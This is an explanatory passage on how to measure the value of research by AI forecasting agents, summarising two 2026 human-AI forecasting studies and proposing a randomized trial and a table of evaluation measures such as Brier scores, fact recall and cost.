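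In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) reports a pilot in which 77 people forecast Polymarket questions in teams of three, with or without a language model. Ming sorted the people who had a model by how they used it. Nine people who reasoned back and forth with it scored 0.038 (lower is better), close to the market's 0.035. Another nine, who used it to check a guess they had already made, scored 0.317, worse than always forecasting 50%. The other 24 mostly adopted the model's answer and scored 0.104.

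These differences don't show that one way of using a model causes better forecasts, because Ming assigned the labels afterwards and the groups also differed in curiosity and intellectual humility. It is fairer to compare everyone who had a model, at about 0.136 when the three groups are averaged, with everyone who didn't, at 0.147. The models alone averaged 0.055, so most people would have done better by copying the model exactly.

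A more recent study, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), has a better design for measuring how much research helps. Small groups discussed 34 baseball games in an online chat and agreed on forecasts. Some groups had an agent that contributed information and answered requests. The researchers reshuffled the groups after each set of questions, and every game had groups with and without the agent, so an upset affected both sides of the comparison equally. However, 34 games is still a small sample, and sports forecasts may need less research than political ones.

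A good trial would randomly give people one of four things for each question: no help, the agent's evidence without its probability, its probability without the evidence, or both. If people did as well with the probability alone as with both, the evidence would have added nothing. The trial should give everyone the same time limit, use hundreds of questions, and also score the agent alone. It should include some forecasts that the agent got badly wrong, because evidence is especially valuable if it helps people notice when to overrule the agent.

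### A practical set of measures

Measuring all of this requires several numbers, but a test could collect the following measures from one set of about 1,400 open questions. The human checks and trials need only part of the set.

| Measure | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Brier score with search and closed-book, on questions that opened after the model's release | Shows how much research improved the agent's own forecasts |
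| Brier scores of two or three fixed models that read each agent's saved pages | Separates the quality of the evidence from the agent's judgement |
| Share of important facts found, from a pooled list marked by people who don't know the outcome | Depends less on luck, needs fewer questions and also works for distant forecasts |
| Change in the forecast after added copies of a report and after new independent reports | Shows whether the agent can tell repetition from new evidence |
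| Best mixture of the agent's forecast and the market price, with weights fitted on other questions | Shows whether the research adds anything to a free forecast |
| Cost, time, searches and pages per question | Shows whether a better score is worth its price |
| People's accuracy with the evidence, the probability, both or neither | Shows whether the research is useful to someone who has to make the decision |

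The fixed readers also test the list of important facts. If an agent finds more of the listed facts but the readers forecast no better from its pages, the list probably contains the wrong facts, and builders shouldn't train agents to find them.
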